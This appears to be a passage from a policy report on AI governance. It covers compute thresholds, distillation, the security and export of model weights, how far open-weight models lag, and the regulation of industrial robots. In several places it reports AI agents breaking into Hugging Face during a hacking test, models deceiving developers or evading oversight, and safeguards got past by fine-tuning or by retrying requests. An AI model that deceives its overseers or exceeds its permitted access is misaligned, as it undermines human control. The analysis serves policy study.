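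The lower EU tier is far larger. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the compute threshold in the EU's test for general-purpose models. Roughly one in ten of them was above 10^25 FLOP, so about nine-tenths had at most the lighter duties.

### Reports of a new EU threshold

The AI Act's threshold for systemic AI models dates from 2023, and politicians have wanted to change it almost since the duties began. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the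 year's priorities.

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, even though tens of models were about to pass it. The Commission could change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a legal order that fills in details of an EU law. It doesn't appear to have adopted one, and its guidelines and FAQ still give the threshold as 10^25.

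There also doesn't seem to be an official list of systemic-risk models. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, subject to protections for confidential business information. Until the list appears, outsiders can estimate which models should have the heavier duties but can't see which ones the Commission thinks do.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

A compute threshold doesn't work as a safety test, because a given amount of training produces more capability each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is almost a threefold fall each year. The estimate is uncertain, and the fast end of their range is a more than fivefold fall each year.

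If a capability needs C FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = C ÷ g^t

The table follows a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The chip numbers are calculated for a 90-day run at the H100 speed used in the data-centre examples above.

| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed now | 10^25 FLOP (3,200 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP (3,200 H100s) |
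| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP (about 360 H100s) | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP (about 90 H100s) |
| Time until it falls below 10^23 FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

After two years at either rate, the developer would no longer have to notify the Commission, though the model could do the same things. A few years later, the model would also fall below the rough test for a general-purpose model. The Commission could still treat it as one under the guidelines if it was clearly versatile, but officials would first have to know about it.

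The same threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI projects that the largest training run will keep growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030. GPT-4 (2023) used about twice the EU threshold, and Grok-3 (early 2025) used 46 times the threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier when legislators chose the threshold. Such a model may be fairly ordinary today, but its developer still has the full set of duties.

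Raising the compute threshold would exempt more companies with unremarkable models, as France and Germany want, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models. Lowering it would cover more of both. No single threshold can exempt the unremarkable models and still cover the efficient ones, because frontier models use increasing amounts of compute while the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

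### Distillation and later training

Distillation speeds up the fall. A developer has a large "teacher" model produce answers and trains a smaller "student" on them, so the student gains some of the teacher's ability at much lower cost. The European Commission lets providers leave the computation used to train the teacher out of the student's total, but they must count the computation used to generate the answers, including discarded ones, unless the resulting data is public.

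Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It writes a trillion tokens of training material at about two operations per parameter per token, and a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens in all, at about six:

- Generating the material: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

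The student model's official total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. Including the teacher model's training would raise the total to more than five times the threshold.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute makes some sense, because one teacher can have hundreds of students, some of them tiny. Counting all of it toward each student would give a phone app's language model the same duties as a frontier system. But the rule relies on the Commission to designate capable students, which is slower than an automatic trigger and depends on someone noticing the model.

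Training after the main run is less of a gap in the law. Both the EU and California count the original developer's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward their thresholds, so a model can cross one months after its main run. Improvements by someone else are harder to cover. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that makes another developer's model much more capable with a small amount of well-chosen training doesn't become its provider.

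### Possible legal repairs

Kumar and Manning suggest one alternative, a threshold that moves with the frontier. Their median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a workload regulators could plan for.

A moving threshold can release developers from their duties when another company does an unusually large run, even though their own models are no safer. Grok-3 was the largest run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, which would have put the cutoff at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Only six of the 25 models with estimates would have met it, and Mistral, Nvidia and the Chinese developers would no longer have been covered. Regulators would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

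The 2025 version of the RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. That threshold would have exempted hobbyists. A regulator would still need evidence of which model a company had distilled, and a foreign competitor that copied a model's answers without permission would have little reason to supply it.

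Capability tests measure what legislators care about more directly than compute thresholds do. The EU could use them without a new law, because the AI Act already lets the Commission add benchmarks and designate individual models. But according to LexisNexis, the Commission gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a low priority for 2026. That seems a poor choice. Compute thresholds give good early notice of very large training runs, but designation is the EU's main way to reach dangerous models that need much less compute, and there will be more of these each year if efficiency keeps improving.

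Duties on companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would cover a large developer's small distilled model but not necessarily a start-up's equally capable one.

### Experiments and internal use

All these thresholds count the computation behind particular models, but most of a developer's compute goes to other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released, and other laboratories show a similar pattern. If experiments also took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of its total compute.

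Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e. At the training speed used earlier, that many chips could perform 10^25 operations in about eight hours and 10^26 in a little over three days, if a developer could use them all on one job. Over a full year they could perform about 1.1 × 10^28, more than a thousand times the EU threshold.

Almost none of this has to appear in a notification. A developer could run a hundred experimental models at 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, or 5 × 10^26 in total, without any of them crossing a threshold. The EU guidelines also exclude from a model's compute count exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the model, but it also means that a law can cover every model a company releases while the officials enforcing it know very little about the research that produced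 them.

The table compares how far each law reaches into the company.

| | Small experiments | Large model never released | Internal use of a model the company also sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Only for some internal uses | Yes, as part of the model's life |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes, for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| China's interim measures | No | No | No, only the public service |

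The EU's position on unreleased models is the least clear. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission says that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the processes it is used for are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model to screen European job applicants would probably be covered, while one that uses it to design the next model's training could argue that this is research.

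In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission expects providers to assess risks from the start of the main training run, but only for models they mean to put on the EU market. A company that said it hadn't yet decided whether to release a model might use it internally for months before accepting any duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means on this point.

SB 53 reaches further because it applies to developers based on the models they train. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if no one outside the company ever uses the model, and a large frontier developer must plan for the possibility that a model evades oversight inside the company. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. For an unreleased model, the public would see a general plan, and the state would see a summary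 of whatever the developer had assessed.

California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. Loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

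## Whether rules still hold once model weights are released or stolen

Most of the laws in the previous section put duties on the company that trained a model, but that company can't change or switch off a copy that someone else runs.

### How weights differ from chips

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. The file fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas a second cluster of chips costs about as much as the first.

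Seizing a smuggled chip puts it out of use, but seizing a drive removes only one copy of the weights, and there may be no way to learn how many others exist. Copying also leaves no physical trace. The developer's network logs may show a large outgoing transfer, but outsiders can't normally see those logs.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get around a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. The copy in use may therefore behave quite differently from the version the developer tested.

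### Private, hosted and published weights

What a regulator can check depends on who is running the model:

| Where the weights are | Whom an authority can act against | What it can check | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with the developer | The developer | Security, testing and internal use, given access to the company | Get back a stolen copy |
| Hosted for customers | The developer and any cloud company running the model | All of that, plus customer checks, monitoring and safeguards | Follow what customers do with the answers |
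| Published | The original developer, large hosts and any users it can identify | Testing before release, and how hosts behave | Correct or withdraw the copies |

Hosting allows the most checks, because customers receive only the model's answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, says that closed developers can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, control access and withdraw the model. A regulator can test some of these measures by opening an account and sending requests the model should refuse. But a host could lie about which model it is running, and Ansari includes this among the ways a company could defeat oversight.

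Publishing a model's weights permanently removes these options for copies that other people run. The original developer may still face a penalty for skipping a promised test, but the penalty won't change the model on anyone else's computer.

### Theft and security levels

Theft also ends a developer's exclusive control of a model, and the developer may not notice. The thief doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to match the stolen one, and could take a model the developer has never released.

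The research organisation RAND proposed a scale for protection against theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers |
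| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

An auditor can confirm that a company encrypts its weights and limits how many employees can copy them, and can hire hackers to attempt a theft. If the hackers fail, that is decent evidence that the company meets SL2 but weak evidence that it meets SL4, since few hired testers have an intelligence agency's time and resources.

Much of the public information comes from developers themselves. When Anthropic introduced stricter protection with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state attackers, a goal that would correspond to SL3 at most. A goal from well over a year ago doesn't establish which level Anthropic or anyone else meets today.

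Under the EU's code of practice, signatories with systemic-risk models commit to planning for attacks by insiders and by outsiders who don't work for a state, which is close to SL3. This commitment ends for a model once anyone can download a more capable one. A thief would then gain little from the weaker model, though a model that is weaker overall could still be better at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens.

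California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, but it counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model and no one was killed or injured, the developer would apparently have no duty under that provision to tell the state.

### How far open models lag behind

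If nobody steals or leaks a closed model, its capabilities still become available elsewhere when an open-weight model matches them. Four sets of tests give broadly similar estimates of how long this takes:

| Test | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, individual hacking skills | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
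| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. The time gap rises to six months if the open model has to score higher, not just come within the margin of error.

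How far an open-weight model appears to lag depends on which model it is compared with. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

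AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these simulations as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and the simulations lack the active defenders found in well-protected networks.

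The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models was narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for most of 2025, but it may not keep shrinking. In April 2026 the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and its July results don't show how soon open models will match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, but this comes from a different test, so it doesn't establish that the gap has widened again.

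### What a rule on closed models would achieve

Suppose a law requires closed models to refuse help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and open-weight models gain the same ability four to seven months after it first appears. The law then covers every model with that ability for between a third and just over half of the first year. Once open-weight models catch up, attackers can use one of them instead.

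The useful period is shorter if officials act only after the ability appears:

protected time = notice before release + lag − time officials need to act

If the lag is four months and officials need three months to write and apply a rule, they have one month left. If the developer warns them two months before release, they have three months left. Early reporting is therefore quite useful even when it doesn't lead to any restriction.

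A rule on closed models still has some value, because it applies to the most capable models available at any given time. Defenders can use the time before open models catch up to repair their systems, and AISI describes this gap as preparation time. The rule would also deter people who use whichever chatbot is most convenient. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, asks whether limiting access controls a capability or only determines who has to look elsewhere for it. After a few months, a well-organised criminal group could probably find the capability elsewhere.

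Open models can cause harm even when they are behind the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. This worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 each time.

### Open-weight models under EU law

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to open-weight models as well as closed ones, but many leading open-weight models appear to have been trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for presuming systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 3% below the threshold, and that Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took about half the threshold. The European Commission would have to designate these models individually for the duties to apply to their developers.

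The Commission can also tell a provider to withdraw or recall a model. If the model is hosted, that could end public access within hours. If the provider has published the weights, it could do little more than take down its own download page.

### American export controls on weights

The US government first tried to control weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The rule would have required export licences for the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Just Security, the rule deliberately left out open models. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them openly.

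On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that officials cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

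The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who receives an answer never sees the weights, so the company hasn't "released" the model's technology to that customer. The government might reply that customers can use the answers to train a copy. But export law already excludes compiled software from its rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled person could reverse-engineer its source code. Giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights would probably count as a release.

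A customer sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the whole episode lasted 18 days.

The episode is good evidence that a government can enforce a decision about hosted weights, since one letter made two models unavailable worldwide. It also shows that this power is blunt when a provider doesn't know who its customers are. The order had no effect on published weights, and the day after it was issued, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well behind the strongest American closed models.

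### China's proposed licences

In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed controls that would apply at a more useful point, before a developer publishes anything. Their draft would require licences to export the weights and core technology of advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or performance at a leading global level, which the draft explains as ranking in the world's top ten.

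As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test, and four met the second. The third test is broad because rankings differ and a model could qualify on a single measure, such as how often people use it. The draft does not cover anything already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. They could also design models with just under two trillion parameters.

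It is less clear whether publishing weights would count as an export. An interim registration duty took effect immediately, and it lists three triggers: selling technology, licensing it abroad and transferring control to a foreign owner. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Foreigners could still use the models online, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The Chinese draft would thus control the weights but not hosted access, almost the reverse of the June order in the United States.

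The consultation ran until 15 November. Even a strict final rule might not end open releases, because the Chinese government also wants the influence they bring. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in the same July speech. If officials did refuse many licences, the open-weight models available outside China could fall much further behind closed ones, since many of the best open models are Chinese. Other governments would have little say in those licensing decisions.

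The First Amendment would be another obstacle to requiring a licence to publish weights in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### Does openness make auditing easier?

Supporters of open models argue that publishing a model improves oversight because anyone with enough computing power can test it without asking its developer. R Street compares this with open-source software, where public scrutiny helps find flaws. In the legal scholar Nita Farahany's summary, people who worry most about bias tend to favour openness because researchers can examine the weights, while those who fear catastrophe tend to favour closed models.

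The argument is right about testing. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Outsiders who have the weights also don't have to trust the developer to give them the same model it gives customers.

But an auditor needs more than the weights. Developers usually keep the training data and code private, as ChinaTalk points out, so an auditor can observe a dangerous behaviour without learning how it arose. An auditor who tests the published version also learns little about the many versions that other people modify.

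Fixing a fault in a released model is harder than finding it. When researchers find a flaw in a browser, its developer issues a repair and most users want to install it. An AI developer can also publish a safer model, but a criminal who uses the old model because it complies with harmful requests has no reason to switch. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. That weakness is now public, and nobody can remove it from the existing copies.

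On the scale used here, an open-weight model can therefore be easy to test but still not count as auditable, because an auditable model must be subject to a legal duty that tests can check. For published models, the most useful duties apply before release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes one version, which would give American developers some protection from antitrust law if they regularly published models that had passed independent risk evaluations. A similar argument in Tech Policy Press is that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but exempting them from risk reduction would also be wrong.

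Testing a model before its weights are released is practical. The British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest frontier models. But neither body could have ordered Moonshot, a Chinese company, to delay the release if the result had been alarming.

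### What governments can regulate after release

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints. The clearest chokepoints are the companies that run open models for others, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks. The duties that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers, such as identity checks, could also apply to these companies. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model but that controls on the host's platform can survive.

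App stores can remove an app built on a dangerous model, and download sites can delete the model's files. These measures would make the model harder for casual users to find, but they would not affect someone who had already saved a copy.

The need for chips offers another limited control. Storing two trillion parameters takes one to two terabytes of memory, depending on how far the user compresses them, which means 13 to 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Most individuals can't afford that many, but it is far fewer than the roughly 750 H100s at which the new American rule on remote access begins. The chips would draw at most about 35 kilowatts, so a search for large data centres wouldn't find them. An attacker can also rent computing power for a single task. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

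Hardware becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Combining that with the lag estimates gives a rough timeline for a new capability:

| Time since a closed model first had it | What a user needs | Whom rules can apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4–7 months | An account with a closed developer | The developer |
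| From then until about a year | An open model and a server, owned or rented | The publisher, hosts and chip owners |
| After about a year | A home computer with a good graphics chip | Mainly the user |

The last step is the least certain, because small models may take longer to match larger ones on the long, complicated tasks that worry security agencies most. Large hosts will probably still serve most ordinary users after home computers can run the same models, so rules on hosts could cover a large share of use but miss the people most determined to avoid them.

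## Whether industrial robots and automated factories can be covered

A model can act on the physical world only through people or machines, and most of the rules described so far do not cover the machines. Some researchers treat factories as strategic capacity, because AI that could direct robots well might use them to build more robots, chip plants and weapons.

### The industrial explosion

The research organisation Forethought calls this possibility an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, assume that AI can do cognitive work as well as top human experts and that there is plenty of it. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide what follows into three phases:

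1. AI directs human workers, so existing factories produce more. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become twice as productive and that better management would triple firms' output.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories they need.
3. Manufacturers learn to build with atomic precision, which could allow tiny machines to copy themselves very quickly.

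The second phase matters most here. A company can build a second factory today, but it still has to find people to staff it. If robots did the work, each factory could help produce the next factory and the robots to run it, so growth would compound.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots might double in about a year with current physical technology, though they expect the earliest doublings to take a few years. They then apply experience curves, which relate falling costs to rising production. On their middle assumption, each thousandfold increase in production makes doubling ten times faster. They think production could grow a billionfold before energy runs short, which would cut the doubling time from a year to about nine hours. Their cautious estimate is a few days. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond existing data, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories or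 other equipment might improve more slowly than robots.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) avoids assumptions about future technology by using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He asks how fast those industries could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work. He finds that the cost of the robots matters little, because a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

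How much output people consume matters more. As a simplification:

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ (maximum growth rate × share of output reinvested)

One of the central estimates in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) is a maximum growth rate of 0.788 a year, assuming factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency. The economy would then double in about 11 months if it reinvested everything, in 21 months if it reinvested half, and in 4.4 years if it reinvested a fifth, which is roughly today's share. Construction delays would lengthen all of these doubling times.

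Binder thinks regulation would slow this process but probably not stop it. A country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including weapons production. A government might therefore refuse limits on its factories even if it accepted limits on its AI laboratories.

### Why it might not happen

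Jones and Tonetti make the main economic objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest one limits total output. If machines can do 99 of the 100 tasks in making a car, the number of cars still depends on how fast people do the last one. If automation continues its historical pattern, US growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Even if they assume the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth doesn't become explosive until around 2060. They describe these numbers as preliminary.

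Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move over to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer for simple jobs but a weaker one for jobs that take years to learn, since a former warehouse worker can't immediately repair a lithography machine.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's faster case once machines take over the last tasks, and Binder accepts that forecasts of slow growth could be right if full automation doesn't arrive. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether and when AI can do everything, which can't be determined from economic tables.

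Readers of Binder's work have also argued that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder doubts this, since chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he says he hasn't investigated it in detail. If the readers are right, rules on chip supply would also limit how fast robots could multiply.

### How many robots there are and where

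So far, the number of industrial robots shows no sign of explosive growth. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the estimated number in use grew by 9% in 2025, a rate at which it doubles about every eight years. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian news report, gives the federation's figures as 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed during the year. The federation expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

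China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States came next with almost 38,500, followed by Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those five countries accounted for about 80% of installations.

China's share of all robots in use is smaller than its share of new installations because its lead in installations is fairly recent. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that China had just over 2 million of the world's 4.66 million robots in 2024, or about 43%. The 2025 installations would bring that to roughly 45%. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, so the United States has much less influence over robots than over chips. The two countries together host about 82% of AI compute but installed 65% of new robots, with nine in ten of those going to China.

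The best-known manufacturers include Fanuc and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB of Switzerland, and Kuka, a German company with a Chinese owner. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025, slightly less than the year before but far above their average of about 28% over the previous decade.

### Humanoids and robots that run on AI models

Humanoid robots attract more attention than factory arms but are still rare. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Its definition doesn't require legs, and the count excludes consumer and military models. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids of all kinds.

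Only forecasts are available for the whole of 2026. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000. Denain and Rivière find that production has been doubling every six months. If that continued, it would give 64,000, but they consider the trend unreliable because it starts from so few machines. Even 90,000 would be less than 2% of the number of industrial robots in use.

There appears to be no published figure for how many robots run on general-purpose AI models, but the share is probably very small. It would be 0.3% if every humanoid made in 2025 ran on such a model and no other robot did. Many humanoids sold that year went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI, and carmakers were testing them in single digits or tens. Among ordinary industrial robots, 59% of new installations load machines or move things, and 16% weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global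 industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. A robot can do much of that work by repeating a fixed routine.

That share could rise faster than the number of robots, because a factory can sometimes add a camera and new software to an old arm. Counting robots would not detect these upgrades. Binder notes that language models can already control robot arms, and that newer systems can fold laundry and assemble boxes.

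### What machine-safety law checks

The most developed rules on robots protect the people who work near them. EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's hazards, reduce them and document the result before selling the machine. Manufacturers can do this themselves for most machines, but they need an outside assessment for certain high-risk products, including safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour.

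ISO 10218, an international standard revised in 2025, sets specific safety requirements for industrial robots, covering matters such as emergency stops, protective barriers and how a robot should behave when a person comes close. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but it gives manufacturers and factory inspectors the same criteria for judging a robot's safety.

These rules are auditable in the sense used here, since an inspector can press the emergency stop and check that the robot stops. But a robot can pass every test while building weapons or more robots. The AI Act's duties on AI in regulated products won't address this soon, because the EU has postponed them until August 2028, and they too mainly concern health, safety and people's rights.

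The Machinery Regulation will also take a long time to cover most European robots, because it applies mainly to newly sold ones. The EU has about 712,000 industrial robots, or 14% of the world total, and installed 60,500 in 2025. At that pace, replacing them all would take almost 12 years.

### American and Chinese security measures

The United States has gone further with humanoids and four-legged robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve many electronic devices before they can be sold, barred imports of new foreign-made models. It did so by adding them to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk (Chen, 2026, *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*). In its security finding, the government warned that foreign agents could use the robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer"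 them (quoted in Liu, 2026, *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*).

The ban mainly targets China, which supplied 90% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the FCC was expected to exempt many suppliers from other countries. The ban doesn't apply to models that already had approval, although the FCC could withdraw that approval.

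Ordinary factory arms seem to be outside the US ban on Chinese robots. TechSpot's *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters* (2026) describes the FCC's category as devices that can move, sense their surroundings and connect to networks. An industrial arm could fit part of that description, but the news reports mention only humanoid and four-legged machines.

China mostly promotes robots rather than restricting them. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that puts robots at the centre of the country's industrial system. China's main leverage over foreign manufacturers is in materials. Many robot motors contain rare-earth magnets, and China tightened export controls on rare earths in 2025. It also threatened to respond to the FCC ban with "necessary measures".

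None of these rules takes effect when a fleet reaches a certain size or a group of factories reaches a certain production capacity. The FCC approves designs, so a manufacturer needs only one approval for a model whether it sells ten units or 100,000. Safety law likewise applies to each robot individually, even in a factory with 5,000 of them.

Under the Machinery Regulation, someone who changes a machine after sale, including by updating its software, can take on the manufacturer's duties. This applies only if the manufacturer hadn't planned the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protection. An update that lets 10,000 robot arms assemble other arms probably doesn't count as such a "substantial modification" if the arms are no more dangerous to the people around them, however much it adds to the factory's productive power.

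### Whether robots pass the tests applied to chips

The case for governing chips depends on whether officials can detect, withhold and count them and trace them to a few suppliers, all of which is harder to do with robots.

Robots working in a factory could be hard to detect. Binder assumes that a humanoid draws about one kilowatt, so 1,000 of them would use about a megawatt, which could easily pass for a large factory's normal demand. Satellite images would show the building but not who or what was working inside. Mass production of robots would be easier to spot. Denain and Rivière calculate from the planned output of one American plant that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equivalent to 20 of Tesla's Texas plants.

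Export controls can block robot sales to a country, but they can't stop it from installing robots it makes itself. Foreign suppliers accounted for about 159,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025. Without them, China would still have installed 195,000, five times as many as the United States. China is much further from being able to replace foreign AI chips with its own.

Robots have serial numbers, but there is no common unit for measuring what they can do. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, along with 16 million drones and 570,000 robotic arms. In a simple count, the arms would be about 1% of the total. Even a complete count of arms would leave out machine tools, conveyors and other automated equipment that may matter as much to a factory's output.

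The federation's stock figure is an estimate, not a list of machines. Adding the 2025 installations to the 2024 stock gives 5.27 million, so the reported 5.08 million implies that about 190,000 older robots were removed from the count. The federation estimates these retirements from an assumed working life rather than by checking each factory.

China alone has more than 140 humanoid robot manufacturers. Three Chinese companies dominate the market for now, and one of them, Unitree, has just under a fifth of it. No company in the industry has a position like TSMC's in advanced chips.

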